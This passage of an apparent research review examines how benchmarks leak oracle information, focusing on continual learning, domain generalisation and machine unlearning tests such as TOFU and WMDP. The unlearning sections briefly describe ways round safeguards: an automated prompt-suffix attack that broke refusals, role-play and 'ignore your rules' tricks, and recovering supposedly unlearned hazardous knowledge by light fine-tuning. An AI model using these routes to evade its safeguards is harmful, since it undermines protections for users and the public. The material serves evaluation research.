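### What would a realistic test require?

Farquhar and Gal propose five requirements, which they illustrate with a Mars rover that meets new kinds of terrain:

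1. Later tasks should resemble earlier ones closely enough to cause confident mistakes. Permuted MNIST, a popular test that shuffles the pixels differently for each task, doesn't meet this requirement. It is like randomly rewiring the rover's sensors whenever the ground changes.
2. All tasks should share the same outputs, as the rover uses the same motors everywhere.
3. The test should not supply task labels. A rover that could reliably tell rock from dust might simply learn a separate way of driving on each.
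4. The system should not be free to retrain on old tasks. The rover would have to drive back to the old terrain first.
5. There should be more than two tasks.

They don't insist that every experiment meet all five, but they want researchers to say clearly which are missing. The simplest test that meets them all is split MNIST with one shared set of ten outputs and no labels.

Their experiments suggest that omitting some requirements is more misleading than omitting others. Separate outputs or task labels made weak and strong methods look alike, even on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures. The difference between full generative replay and VCL with a few stored examples was clear after five tasks but not after two. But the regularisation methods still did badly when allowed several passes through the whole series of tasks. Breaking the fourth requirement therefore inflated their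 scores less than breaking the others did. It is also the requirement that Ashtekar and colleagues would drop when a company keeps its old data anyway.

### Can a system work out the label for itself?

If a system can identify the task from the input, a benchmark that supplies the label has given away little. Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, start from a network with random weights $W$, which they never train. For each task $i$, they learn a mask $M^i$, a pattern of ones and zeros that keeps some connections and removes the rest. To identify the task at test time, the system blends all $k$ masks, giving each a weight $\alpha_i = 1/k$:

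$$p(\alpha) = f\Big(x,\; W \odot \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i M^i\Big)$$

The right mask should produce a confident prediction, which means one with low entropy $H$. The system calculates how a small increase in each weight would change the entropy, and picks the mask that would lower it fastest:

$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\max_i \left(-\frac{\partial H(p(\alpha))}{\partial \alpha_i}\right)$$

This takes a single gradient calculation. After 250 permuted MNIST tasks, the system was 94.9% accurate without labels, working from one image at a time. In van de Ven and Tolias's experiments, a version of EWC scored 33.9% after only ten tasks.

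However, Farquhar and Gal criticise permuted MNIST for making tasks too different. When Wortsman and colleagues made the tasks more alike by rotating the digits in steps of 10 degrees, they used 128 images from each task to identify it. Knowing that 128 inputs come from the same task is also oracle information, unless conditions change slowly enough for a real system to assume it. Wortsman and colleagues also report that the method fails when a network is overconfident on the wrong task.

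*Lifelong Learning Without a Task Oracle* (Rios and Itti, 2020) uses simpler tools. A network already trained on ImageNet turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the system summarises each task as a few Gaussian clusters of these lists. It then assigns each new picture to the task with the most probable cluster. Five clusters per task were enough for the two harder benchmarks below. The percentages in brackets show how often the system chose the correct task.

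| Source of the task label | Eight image datasets | 25 permuted MNIST tasks | Ten groups of CIFAR-100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied by the benchmark | 58.0% | 91.2% | 76.9% |
| Gaussian clusters | 55.8% (93.9%) | 91.2% (100%) | 59.4% (68.0%) |
| Task with the most confident output | 25.2% (27.1%) | 76.9% (78.6%) | 44.9% (34.3%) |
| Random guess | 10.9% (13.0%) | 13.3% (3.9%) | 26.0% (10.9%) |

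Replacing the supplied label with clusters lowered the score by only 2.2 points on the eight datasets, but by 17.5 on CIFAR-100, where tasks were groups such as fish and flowers. Rios and Itti attribute the difference partly to low-level image statistics, which vary more between datasets than within one. The clusters may therefore reflect where a picture came from as much as what it shows. Differences in source would not help a deployed system that receives all its pictures from one camera. The third row also shows that choosing the most confident output works much worse on realistic images than on permuted digits.

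Better pretrained networks may make more tasks easy to distinguish. *The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026) describes a system that has a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights) for each task and chooses between them without a task label. It chose almost perfectly among 20 CIFAR-100 tasks. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, its mistakes were spread over all ten tasks.

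Language model researchers often withhold the task label from the start. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) does this on a series of 15 tasks, including sentiment analysis and question answering. But these tasks look quite different from one another, so many of the labels can probably be inferred from the text itself.

The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* points out that identifying the task is itself a class-incremental problem, because the system must learn to distinguish a growing set of tasks. Inferring the task label can work very well when the tasks look different, but most of the original difficulty remains when they look alike.

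### Choosing a model with the test data

A benchmark can also supply oracle information before the test begins. In domain generalisation, a system trains on data from several sources, called domains, and must then work on a domain it has never seen. For example, a medical model might train on scans from three hospitals and then be used at a fourth. In PACS, a standard dataset, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object.

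The obvious baseline is ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools all $n$ training examples and minimises the average error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. ERM does not use the domain each example came from, while specialised methods use it to search for patterns that hold across domains. For example, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for features on which the same final classifier is best in every training domain.

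Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a test suite called DomainBed to compare ERM with eight such methods on seven datasets. Each method got the same network for a given dataset and 20 random choices of settings. They repeated the entire study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. They also compared three rules for choosing among the trained models:

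| Rule for choosing a model | ERM | Best specialised method | Worst specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy on each training domain when left out of training | 63.8% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| Accuracy on held-out images from the test domain (oracle) | 68.9% | 69.4% | 68.2% |

No method beat ERM by as much as one point on average under any rule. ERM also beat the best published results on four standard datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning explain this. They don't think the result refutes the earlier work, since the other methods might improve with the same changes. But it does suggest that some published progress came from the general quality of training. On these datasets, knowing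 which domain an example came from helped very little.

The selection method in the bottom row counts as an oracle because a deployed system would have no labeled data from the new domain to choose a model with. Each time researchers check a model's accuracy on the test domain, they learn something about that domain, and with enough checks they could fit the settings to it. DomainBed limits this by allowing 20 checks per method and none during training.

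Even so, the selection rule can make one method look better than another. In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour helps predict the label, but its reliability varies between domains, and in one domain the relationship is reversed. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models using the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. When they used the test domain (oracle selection), IRM rose to 70.2% and ERM only to 58.5%. The oracle results alone would have shown a clear win for IRM. This dataset also accounts for IRM's small lead over ERM in the oracle average, since IRM was about 1.8 points behind on the other six datasets.

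"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" recommends that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings. Researchers who use the test domain to choose settings should say so, limit their access to it, and avoid comparing their results with baselines tuned without it. The paper also questions whether the datasets are realistic, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few. It considers a change of hospital or city a more realistic challenge.

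### Shifts over time

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) studies changes that happen naturally over time by training models on older data and testing them on newer data in six tasks. It compares 13 approaches, including EWC and versions of the DomainBed methods that treat overlapping time periods as domains. It chooses settings using only data from the training years, so there is no test-domain oracle.

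| Task | ERM, training years | ERM, later years | Best approach, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in school yearbook photos | 98.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Field of a research paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 |

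The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for predicting deaths in hospital, where the score is the area under the ROC curve and guessing gets 50.

ERM, which is ordinary training, came first on only one of the six tasks, the satellite images. But no other approach beat it on more than three, and Yao and colleagues conclude that none was consistently more robust. Some of the wins over ERM may be luck. Across three runs, ERM's score had a standard deviation of 6.2 points on the yearbook photos and 9.0 on deaths in hospital. Both are larger than the gap between ERM and the best approach on that task.

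EWC's penalty wasn't always the reason it did well. On paper titles, EWC scored 50.4%, while plain fine-tuning on one period after another scored 50.3%. Training in chronological order leaves a model better adapted to recent data, which probably explains most of the gain over ERM.

### Do these results hold for large pretrained models?

Recent work mostly supports the DomainBed result, though specialised methods sometimes do better. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) compares ERM on PACS with a method that also uses information about the domain. Both train a simple classifier on features from a pretrained network. With a small DINOv2 network, the specialised method scored 89.0% and ERM scored 87.6%. With a large version of CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions, both scored 98.6%, so the specialised method had almost no room to improve on ERM.

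Using a newer network can also raise scores as much as years of new methods. In a comparison on four DomainBed datasets in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ERM averaged 59.8% with the network DomainBed used. The best specialised method listed for that network reached 61.9%, which shows some progress since 2020, but ERM matched that score with a newer network.

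The size of the gain can depend on which parts of the network are trained. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of about 2 to 4 points on three datasets for a new method when the pretrained part of the network is frozen. When the whole network was trained, on PACS with photographs as the test domain, the method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photographs are the easiest of the four domains for a network pretrained on photographs, so this result may not hold for sketches or cartoons.

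Pretraining isn't enough on some harder shifts. A 2025 survey, *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains*, finds accuracies of only around 60% on large shifts, even after fine-tuning. One test in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) uses first-person videos of people cooking. The best general-purpose model scored 39.7%, against 59.8% for ERM and 64.9% for a specialised method. The general-purpose model wasn't trained on the cooking videos, so its low score isn't a fair measure of what it could learn. The 5-point gap between the specialised method and ERM is more relevant, and larger than any average gain in DomainBed.

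A large pretrained model such as CLIP may have encountered many sketches and cartoons during pretraining, so these domains may not be "unseen" when it is tested on them. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that such leakage often compromises domain generalization tests. Earlier exposure to cartoons is a real advantage if the deployed system will classify ordinary cartoons, but it is oracle information, and makes the score misleading, if the score is supposed to show how the system handles something unfamiliar.

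The evidence on shifts over time is less direct. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) warns that conclusions about networks trained from scratch may not carry over to large pretrained ones. In robot control, Hu and colleagues found that replay needed expert demonstrations and growing storage but didn't improve on plain fine-tuning. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) compares seven methods on T5-Large, a fairly small language model, and finds no winner across two benchmarks. These studies agree with Wild-Time that no method is best everywhere, but none repeats Wild-Time's tests on later years.

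### Removing the information

These experiments suggest a practical test for any benchmark:

1. List everything the benchmark supplies besides the input itself. This may include task labels, boundaries between tasks, batches known to come from one task, domain labels, and data from the test domain for choosing models.
2. Note which items a deployed system would have, and what it would cost to get the others.
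3. Remove one item at a time, or replace it with an estimate or a random value.
4. Record the change in score, both for the method and for a model trained on all the data at once. The second figure shows how much harder the question has become.

Corrupting an item can be more useful than removing it, because real systems often have information that is right most of the time. If a task label is correct with probability $q$, the expected score is roughly

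$$s(q) = q\,s_{\text{right}} + (1-q)\,s_{\text{wrong}}$$

For Rios and Itti's CIFAR-100 test, $s_{\text{right}}$ is 76.9%, and their result with random labels implies that $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is about 19.8%. That is close to one in five, probably because all the tasks share the same five outputs, so a system with the wrong label can still be right by chance. With 68% of labels correct, the formula gives a score of 58.6%, and Rios and Itti measured 59.4%. To stay within 5 points of the score with perfect labels, a system must identify the task correctly about 91% of the time.

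A comparison can easily change two things by accident. In *The Geometry Is the Memory*, the version with the correct label uses one adapter at full strength, while the ordinary version blends three, so the gap between their scores reflects both the label and the blending.

The result also depends on when the information is removed. Removing a label from a finished system shows how much that system relies on it, but a system trained and tuned without the label might have learned to manage. Ideally, a benchmark designer would try both. For pretraining data this is rarely practical, since it would mean training a large model again. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* suggests the less expensive approach of measuring how unfamiliar each test set is to the model and including more difficult, unfamiliar data.

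## Why does a keyword filter pass a test of machine unlearning?

The goal of machine unlearning is to make a model forget some of its training data, which continual learning treats as a failure. A developer may want a model to forget because a person has asked for their information to be deleted, a publisher has complained about a book in the training data, or some of the data could help someone build a weapon.

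Ideally, an unlearned model would behave like one trained from scratch on $S_R = S \setminus S_F$, where $S$ is all the training data and $S_F$ is the part to forget. Retraining a large language model from scratch usually costs too much, and outsiders who want to check the result often don't have the original data. Evaluations therefore rely on proxies, as the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes.

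Tests of unlearning usually use two lists of questions as a proxy, a forget set that the model should no longer answer and a retain set that it should still answer. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a critique of these tests, surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used this structure. TOFU and WMDP were the most influential examples, and 31% of the papers used at least one of them.

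### Invented authors and stand-ins for weapons knowledge

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built TOFU by having GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Since the authors don't exist, a model can only have learned about them from these pairs. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small language model, on all 4,000 pairs until it reproduced most of the answers almost word for word. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors but still answer questions about the rest, about real authors and about the world in general.

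The dataset is small enough that they could also train the ideal model, which never saw the forget set, for comparison. They tried four fine-tuning methods. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the forget set to make the correct answers less likely. None of the four worked well. When the task was to forget two authors, a statistical test still distinguished every resulting model from the ideal one. With more authors to forget, the models that passed the test were no longer usable.

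WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, deals with dangerous knowledge instead of personal data. It consists of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry (3,668 in the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* and 4,157 in another version). Publishing truly dangerous questions and answers would help attackers, so Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) asked about knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms a component of dangerous knowledge, and had experts remove anything sensitive.

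Li and colleagues also checked whether the public questions were good stand-ins for more sensitive ones. Experts had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and the team kept these as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

A method succeeds on WMDP if it lowers accuracy towards the 25% expected from guessing, while leaving scores on general tests such as MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, as high as before. Li and colleagues don't want methods to train on the WMDP questions themselves. A method should learn what to forget from a separate collection of scientific papers and computer code documents. Their own method, which the conference version calls RMU, fine-tunes the model to reduce a quantity of roughly this form:

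$$\lVert M(x_f) - t \rVert^2 + \alpha \, \lVert M(x_r) - M_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

$M(x)$ is the model's internal activity at one layer when it reads the text $x$, and $M_0(x)$ is the original model's activity at that layer for the same text. The hazardous text is $x_f$, the ordinary text is $x_r$, and $t$ is a target that should carry no useful knowledge. The first term disrupts how the model processes hazardous text, and the second preserves how it processes ordinary text. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

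### Searching for a name

The keyword filter works as follows:

1. List the full names of the authors to forget.
2. Let the original model answer the question.
3. Search the question and the answer for an exact match with any name on the list.
4. If there is a match, replace the answer with a fixed refusal. Otherwise, pass the answer on.

In the table, forget accuracy is the share of forget questions that the system refused, and retain accuracy is the share of retain questions that it answered correctly.

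| Authors to forget | Forget questions | Forget accuracy, searching answers only | Forget accuracy, searching questions and answers | Retain accuracy, either version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.92 | 0.997 | 1.0 |

The full version missed one of the 400 questions, because that question and its answer gave only the author's last name. The weaker version, from the earlier guardrail paper by Thaker and colleagues, searched only the answers. It let through answers that didn't repeat the name, such as those that used "he" or "she" for the author.

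The filter works because each question is about only one author, whose name is easy to find. Maini and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to include the author's full name in every question, and where the name is missing from the question, it is nearly always in the answer. A list of names is therefore enough to separate the forget set from the retain set almost perfectly.

More sophisticated guardrails did worse than the keyword filter. A prompt that told the model to forget the authors had no effect on its answers. When Thaker and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each answer contained information about anyone on the list, it caught between 92% and 98% of the forget questions. Llama-2-7B, given ten names to look for, blocked so many answers that retain accuracy fell to 9.9%. An exact text search recognised what to hide better than GPT-4 did, so the test probably rewards something much simpler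 than forgetting.

The same filter would work less well on questions about real people, because many people share a name and a question can identify someone by a nickname, a job or a misspelled name. TOFU contains almost none of these cases, which anyone handling a real deletion request would quickly encounter.

### A score that stops making sense

Maini and colleagues did not intend plain accuracy to be the main measure of forgetting. They proposed the truth ratio, which compares how likely a model finds wrong and right answers to a question $q$:

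$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains five wrong answers, $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right one, and the exponents correct for answer length. A model that has learned the answer has a low ratio. For example, one question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The paraphrase gives her primary genre as historical fiction, and a wrong answer gives it as romance.

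With the filter in place, the system cannot output either sentence, because both contain her name. Both probabilities are zero, so the ratio is zero divided by zero. The same happens with nearly every question in the forget set. The formula assumes that every answer has some chance of appearing, which is true of a bare language model but not of one with a filter.

The ratio matters because TOFU's final score, called forget quality, depends on it. Maini and colleagues calculate the ratio on every forget question, once for the unlearned model and once for the ideal retrained one. They then compare the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between the cumulative distributions:

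$$D = \max_r \left| F_{\text{unlearned}}(r) - F_{\text{retrained}}(r) \right|$$

Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models had the same distribution. A value above 0.05 means the test can't reliably distinguish the models.

*GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did report forget quality for both an output filter and its own, more refined guardrail. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B with two authors to forget. The middle column measures how much of the correct answer's wording a model reproduces.

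| System | Overlap with the forgotten answers | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.985 | 0.000004 |
| Retrained without the two authors | 0.408 | 1.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.482 | 0.007 |
| Output filter | 0.0 | 0.0002 |
| GUARD | 0.391 | 0.165 |

The filter fails because it hides too much. The retrained model doesn't know the answers, but it still writes the right kind of sentence, so many of its words match the correct answer by chance. A fixed refusal has none of these matching words. A user who asks about a person and gets a refusal may also infer that the developer has something to hide about that person, a risk that Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) raise in *BLUR*, a newer benchmark. But a model that imitates the retrained one will invent facts about people, and Thaker and colleagues point out that this can be worse than a refusal where users rely on the answers.

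GUARD gets past the test without changing the weights. A small classifier decides whether a question belongs to the forget set. If it does, the system looks up the matching answer in the forget data, picks out the key phrases and blocks the model from writing them. The model then writes something else, much as the retrained model would. To do this, GUARD has to keep a copy of the data that it is meant to forget. A stricter comparison of outputs can therefore rule out a crude guardrail and still let a clever one through. (With only 40 questions, the test can also miss real differences, so 0.165 doesn't prove that the two models behave the same.)

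### Prompts and filters on WMDP

Each output on WMDP is a single letter, so a filter can't search it for keywords. Thaker and colleagues instead tried two guardrails that act on the question. One added a sentence to the prompt: "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly." The other was an input filter that used Llama-2-7B to decide whether the question involved topics such as biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If the question involved such a topic but didn't suit the exam, the filter told the main model to give a random wrong answer.

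The table compares them with RMU and with SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most for the hazardous text. All columns are percentages except the last, which is a score for conversation quality.

| Method | Biology (lower is better) | Cyber (lower) | Chemistry (lower) | MMLU overall (higher) | MMLU virology (higher) | Conversation (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 52.4 | 7.33 |
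| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 40.7 | 38.0 | 5.48 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 7.10 |
| Prompt | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 6.81 |
| Input filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 | 48.2 | 6.48 |

This is a much weaker result for guardrails than the one on TOFU. RMU brought accuracy on the biology questions close to guessing, while the input filter removed less than half of the original model's advantage over guessing. The filter also did worse than RMU on cybersecurity and conversation. It did better on chemistry, but that comparison isn't fair because Li and colleagues deliberately didn't apply RMU to chemistry.

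The filter clearly beat SSD overall, though. It roughly matched SSD on the forget questions and scored about 16 points higher on MMLU. It also kept most of the model's knowledge of ordinary virology, while RMU reduced the model's score on those questions to the level of guessing. The questions belong to the retain set, so RMU removed a good deal of knowledge that it should have kept.

The filter passes partly because of how the test is designed. WMDP's forget questions need expert knowledge, and the most closely related retain questions come from college exams, so judging whether a question suits a college exam is almost the same as judging which list it came from. A real user might ask a harmless question too advanced for such an exam, and the filter would make the model answer it wrongly.

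Prompts can also hurt a model's performance on unrelated tasks. On an older test about the *Harry Potter* series, Thaker and colleagues told Llama-2-7B to answer as if it had never heard of the books. This halved the model's measured familiarity with the series, and larger models followed the instruction better. But the same prompt cut accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%.

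### A classifier that learned the word "college"

A method called ECO shows how easily a guardrail can fit a test without learning the intended task. It trains a classifier to recognise forget questions, then distorts the model's internal representation of them so the model answers badly. The first version of the ECO paper reported state-of-the-art results on TOFU and WMDP.

Thaker and colleagues found that the WMDP classifier relied on a line that the testing software added to every question. The line introduced a set of multiple-choice questions and named the topic. The retain topics usually had names such as "college biology", while the names of the WMDP topics never included the word "college". The classifier learned to separate the two sets perfectly by checking for this word. Without the added line, its accuracy fell to 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

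ECO's developers had trained the classifier on the test questions, not on the separate documents that Li and colleagues supplied for this purpose. When Thaker and colleagues trained their own classifier on those documents, it did no better than guessing on the questions, probably because scientific articles look nothing like multiple-choice questions. When they trained it on half of the questions instead, it worked on the other half and lowered accuracy on the biology questions to 31.7%, about the same as RMU.

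Splitting the questions in this way is better than training on all of them, but it doesn't remove a cue that runs through the whole set. The word "college" would have worked just as well on the held-out half. (Models can also answer some WMDP questions from the choices alone, which is a separate weakness.)

### Mixing the two sets

TOFU and WMDP both keep forget and retain questions separate, so a method can do well by detecting which kind each question is and treating the whole question as forbidden or allowed. Thaker and colleagues made two harmless changes that make this strategy fail.

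In one experiment on TOFU, each prompt joined a forget question to a retain question. One prompt asked for the name of an author born in Astana on a certain date and then for the name of an author born in Accra. The model should have forgotten the first author and remembered the second. A retrained model made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly.

The unlearned models tended to answer both questions or refuse both. A model fine-tuned to say that it didn't know the forgotten authors refused to answer either question. ECO classified this pair as a retain question and named both authors, although it refused everything on most pairs. Both methods had scored well on retain questions asked alone but did much worse when the same questions came in pairs. Gradient ascent started with a lower retain score but was hardly affected by the pairing, perhaps because it makes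 particular answers less likely and doesn't teach the model to refuse.

The keyword filter would withhold nearly every retain answer in the pairs, because it replaces the whole answer whenever it finds a listed name. A developer could patch this by splitting the prompt into separate questions first, but that would fail on a question that can't be split, such as one asking what two authors have in common.

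The change to WMDP was even smaller. In each MMLU question, Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong choice with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the material the model was meant to forget. They left out questions where "SARS-CoV-2" could have been a correct answer. The new choice was usually absurd, so the questions should have become slightly easier, and for the original model they generally did. But RMU's overall accuracy fell by 28 points, almost to the level of guessing. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did worse than guessing in every category tested.

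RMU's training objective suggests an explanation. RMU changes the model's internal activity whenever the text looks hazardous, and a single term may be enough to trigger this. The disruption then affects the whole question, including parts unrelated to viruses. If this explanation is right, RMU works somewhat like a keyword filter inside the network, except that it spoils the answer instead of refusing.

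Hu and colleagues repeated both experiments on a larger scale for *BLUR*. When they inserted terms from a long list of keywords, RMU's accuracy on MMLU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. This drop was smaller than before, possibly because many of the terms are less common in the material to forget. The accuracy of methods related to gradient ascent barely changed, and for some it rose slightly. Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods make the model unlikely to produce the forbidden terms, which helps it reject them as answers.

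Hu and colleagues also paired questions on three more benchmarks. On the *Harry Potter* test and on RWKU, which is about real celebrities, the overlap between the unlearned model's answers and the original model's retain answers fell by a factor of two to three or more. For example, it fell from 0.31 to 0.14 for gradient ascent on *Harry Potter*. But they don't report this overlap for the original model when it answers pairs, so some of the drop could come from asking two questions at once. The swapped choices are stronger evidence because the original model served as a control.

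### Does hiding knowledge count as removing it?

A filter leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it offers no protection if a developer releases the model or someone steals it. Maini and colleagues reject in-context unlearning, which steers a model through its prompt, for much the same reason. They regard it as prompt engineering that gives no real privacy under the "right to be forgotten", the legal right to have personal data erased.

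Li and colleagues add that a user who gets around a safeguard can't extract knowledge that the model no longer has. They ran an automated attack that searches for text to add to a prompt. It got past the original model's refusals on two questions in fewer than 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps the unlearned model still produced only gibberish. They also trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the unlearned model's internal activity, which did only slightly better than guessing.

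Thaker and colleagues reply that whether a filter is enough depends on the threat model. Unlearning comes too late if the developer has already published the original weights, because people can keep using the old copy. If the developer has never published them, users see only the system's outputs, and a filter can protect those as well as fine-tuning can. Thaker and colleagues apply this argument mainly to private data. For dangerous knowledge, they accept that developers may have reason to replace a public model with a safer one.

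Fine-tuning may not remove the knowledge either. In *BLUR*, Hu and colleagues trained unlearned models a little more on harmless text that didn't contain the answers to the test questions. They then measured how closely each model's answers to the forget questions matched the original model's.

| Benchmark, after gradient ascent | No further training | Meaningless filler text | Text on a neighbouring topic | Text loosely related to the forgotten topic |
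|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter* | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| WMDP | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| RWKU | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Gradient ascent had left the WMDP model writing very unnatural text, so part of its recovery may only mean that it could write sentences again. But that doesn't easily explain why related text helped so much more than filler. Much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights, and a little related text made it accessible. Someone who steals or downloads such a model could deliberately recover the knowledge the same way.

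The two sides also use the word "unlearning" for different things. Thaker and colleagues recommend reserving it for removing the influence of particular training data, and using "censorship" or "alignment" when the aim is to stop a model from discussing a topic. This distinction settles much of the dispute. TOFU imitates a request to delete someone's data, so its scores are misleading if a system that deletes nothing can get nearly full marks. WMDP is about keeping dangerous help away from users. A good filter is a legitimate way to do that, as long as users can reach the model only through an interface and the filter can withstand attempts to get around it. Li and colleagues suggest giving approved researchers an unrestricted model and everyone else the unlearned one. A developer with a filter could do this by switching it off for the approved researchers.

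Thaker and colleagues assumed an honest user in their guardrail experiments, so the experiments don't show that a filter would meet the second condition. The assumption is reasonable for someone looking up an author but not for someone trying to make a weapon.

### Newer benchmarks and newer guardrails

TOFU has remained in wide use even though a keyword filter can pass it. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. Researchers have mostly added to it instead of replacing it. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) tests paraphrases as well as the original questions, and *BLADE* (2026) uses a language model as a judge, because a score based on matching words can miss a leaked fact that has been reworded. *LUME* covers more kinds of content, including short novels and invented biographies with personal details. But *Stress Testing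 Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) repeats the complaint that benchmarks mainly check whether a model answers direct questions.

MUSE, a benchmark that uses news articles, includes a measure that a simple output filter can't pass. The measure uses the probabilities a model gives to an article's words to guess whether the article was in the training data. A score of 0 is ideal. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the original model scored −99.8 both with and without a filter, since a filter doesn't change the model's probabilities. The filter did very well on the other three measures, almost never reproducing the forgotten articles or their facts and keeping all of the model's knowledge of the retained ones.

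Fine-tuning didn't pass convincingly either. Gradient ascent came fairly close with 17.0, but its score for retained knowledge fell to zero. Other methods scored around −96 or overshot to more than 100. Deng and colleagues warn that differences in the articles' dates can distort this measure. The measure also matters only if an attacker can see the probabilities, which some interfaces hide.

*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) retested guardrails on TOFU with newer models and in other languages. One guardrail was a classifier like the one Thaker and colleagues used. The other was Pan and Wang's own system, also called ICCU, which groups the forget questions by topic and has a language model write a refusal rule for each group. When a new question arrives, ICCU compares its meaning with each group and checks the closest rules. The table shows how often each system refused questions about the 20 authors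 to forget.

| Form of the question | Classifier | ICCU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 92.5% |
| Paraphrased | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| French | 49.2% | 93.8% |
| Portuguese | 11.5% | 92.5% |
| Russian | 11.3% | 94.5% |

The classifier's perfect score on the original questions is weak evidence of how it would do in use. ICCU does almost as well on translated questions because it uses a multilingual model to compare questions. It also withstood two common tricks, telling the model to play an unrestricted character and telling it to ignore its rules. Pan and Wang didn't include the name search in these tests. It would probably work in French, where names usually keep their spelling, but not in Russian, which uses a different alphabet.

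On WMDP, ICCU did far better than the input filter of 2024. With Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized language model, it cut biology accuracy from 79.6% to 27.1% and lowered MMLU accuracy only from 74.7% to 73.1%. RMU left biology accuracy at 46.1% and lowered MMLU accuracy to 59.9%. Pan and Wang applied each method to biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in turn. This setup favours a guardrail, because repeated fine-tuning can damage the model further. They acknowledge that ICCU leaves the knowledge in the weights.

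ICCU also seems to have built its WMDP rules from the same questions that later tested it. Pan and Wang say that it used 1,273 biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry items. These add up to 3,668, the exact size of the published question set.

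## Can a safety benchmark be solved without looking at the thing it asks about?

ECO's classifier could sort questions by looking for the word "college", without understanding any of them. Photographs can contain similar shortcuts. In MSSBench chat, each request comes with two photographs, one that makes it safe and one that makes it dangerous. For example, a user asks for the best camera settings for moving trains. One photograph shows a rail yard from above, and the other shows what someone standing on the track would see. Because the request is the same, the label depends only on the photograph. The two items are supposed to be a matched pair, alike in everything except the fact that decides the correct answer.

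In an audit of six benchmarks of this kind, Barrios and Barrios gave all 600 pairs to seven commercial models and asked for a one-word label, "safe" or "unsafe". They compared the models with the rule that any photograph with a side longer than 640 pixels is unsafe. The last column of the table covers a smaller set of pairs, which they selected so that image size would not hint at the label.

| System | All 1,200 cases | Safe cases | Unsafe cases | Corrected set, 176 cases |
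|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 94.3% | 82.5% | 92.0% |
| Image-size rule | 82.3% | 93.0% | 71.7% | 50.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 81.8% | 84.3% | 79.3% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 79.2% | 82.5% | 75.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.8% | 96.5% | 61.2% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 78.3% | 92.5% | 64.2% | 84.1% |
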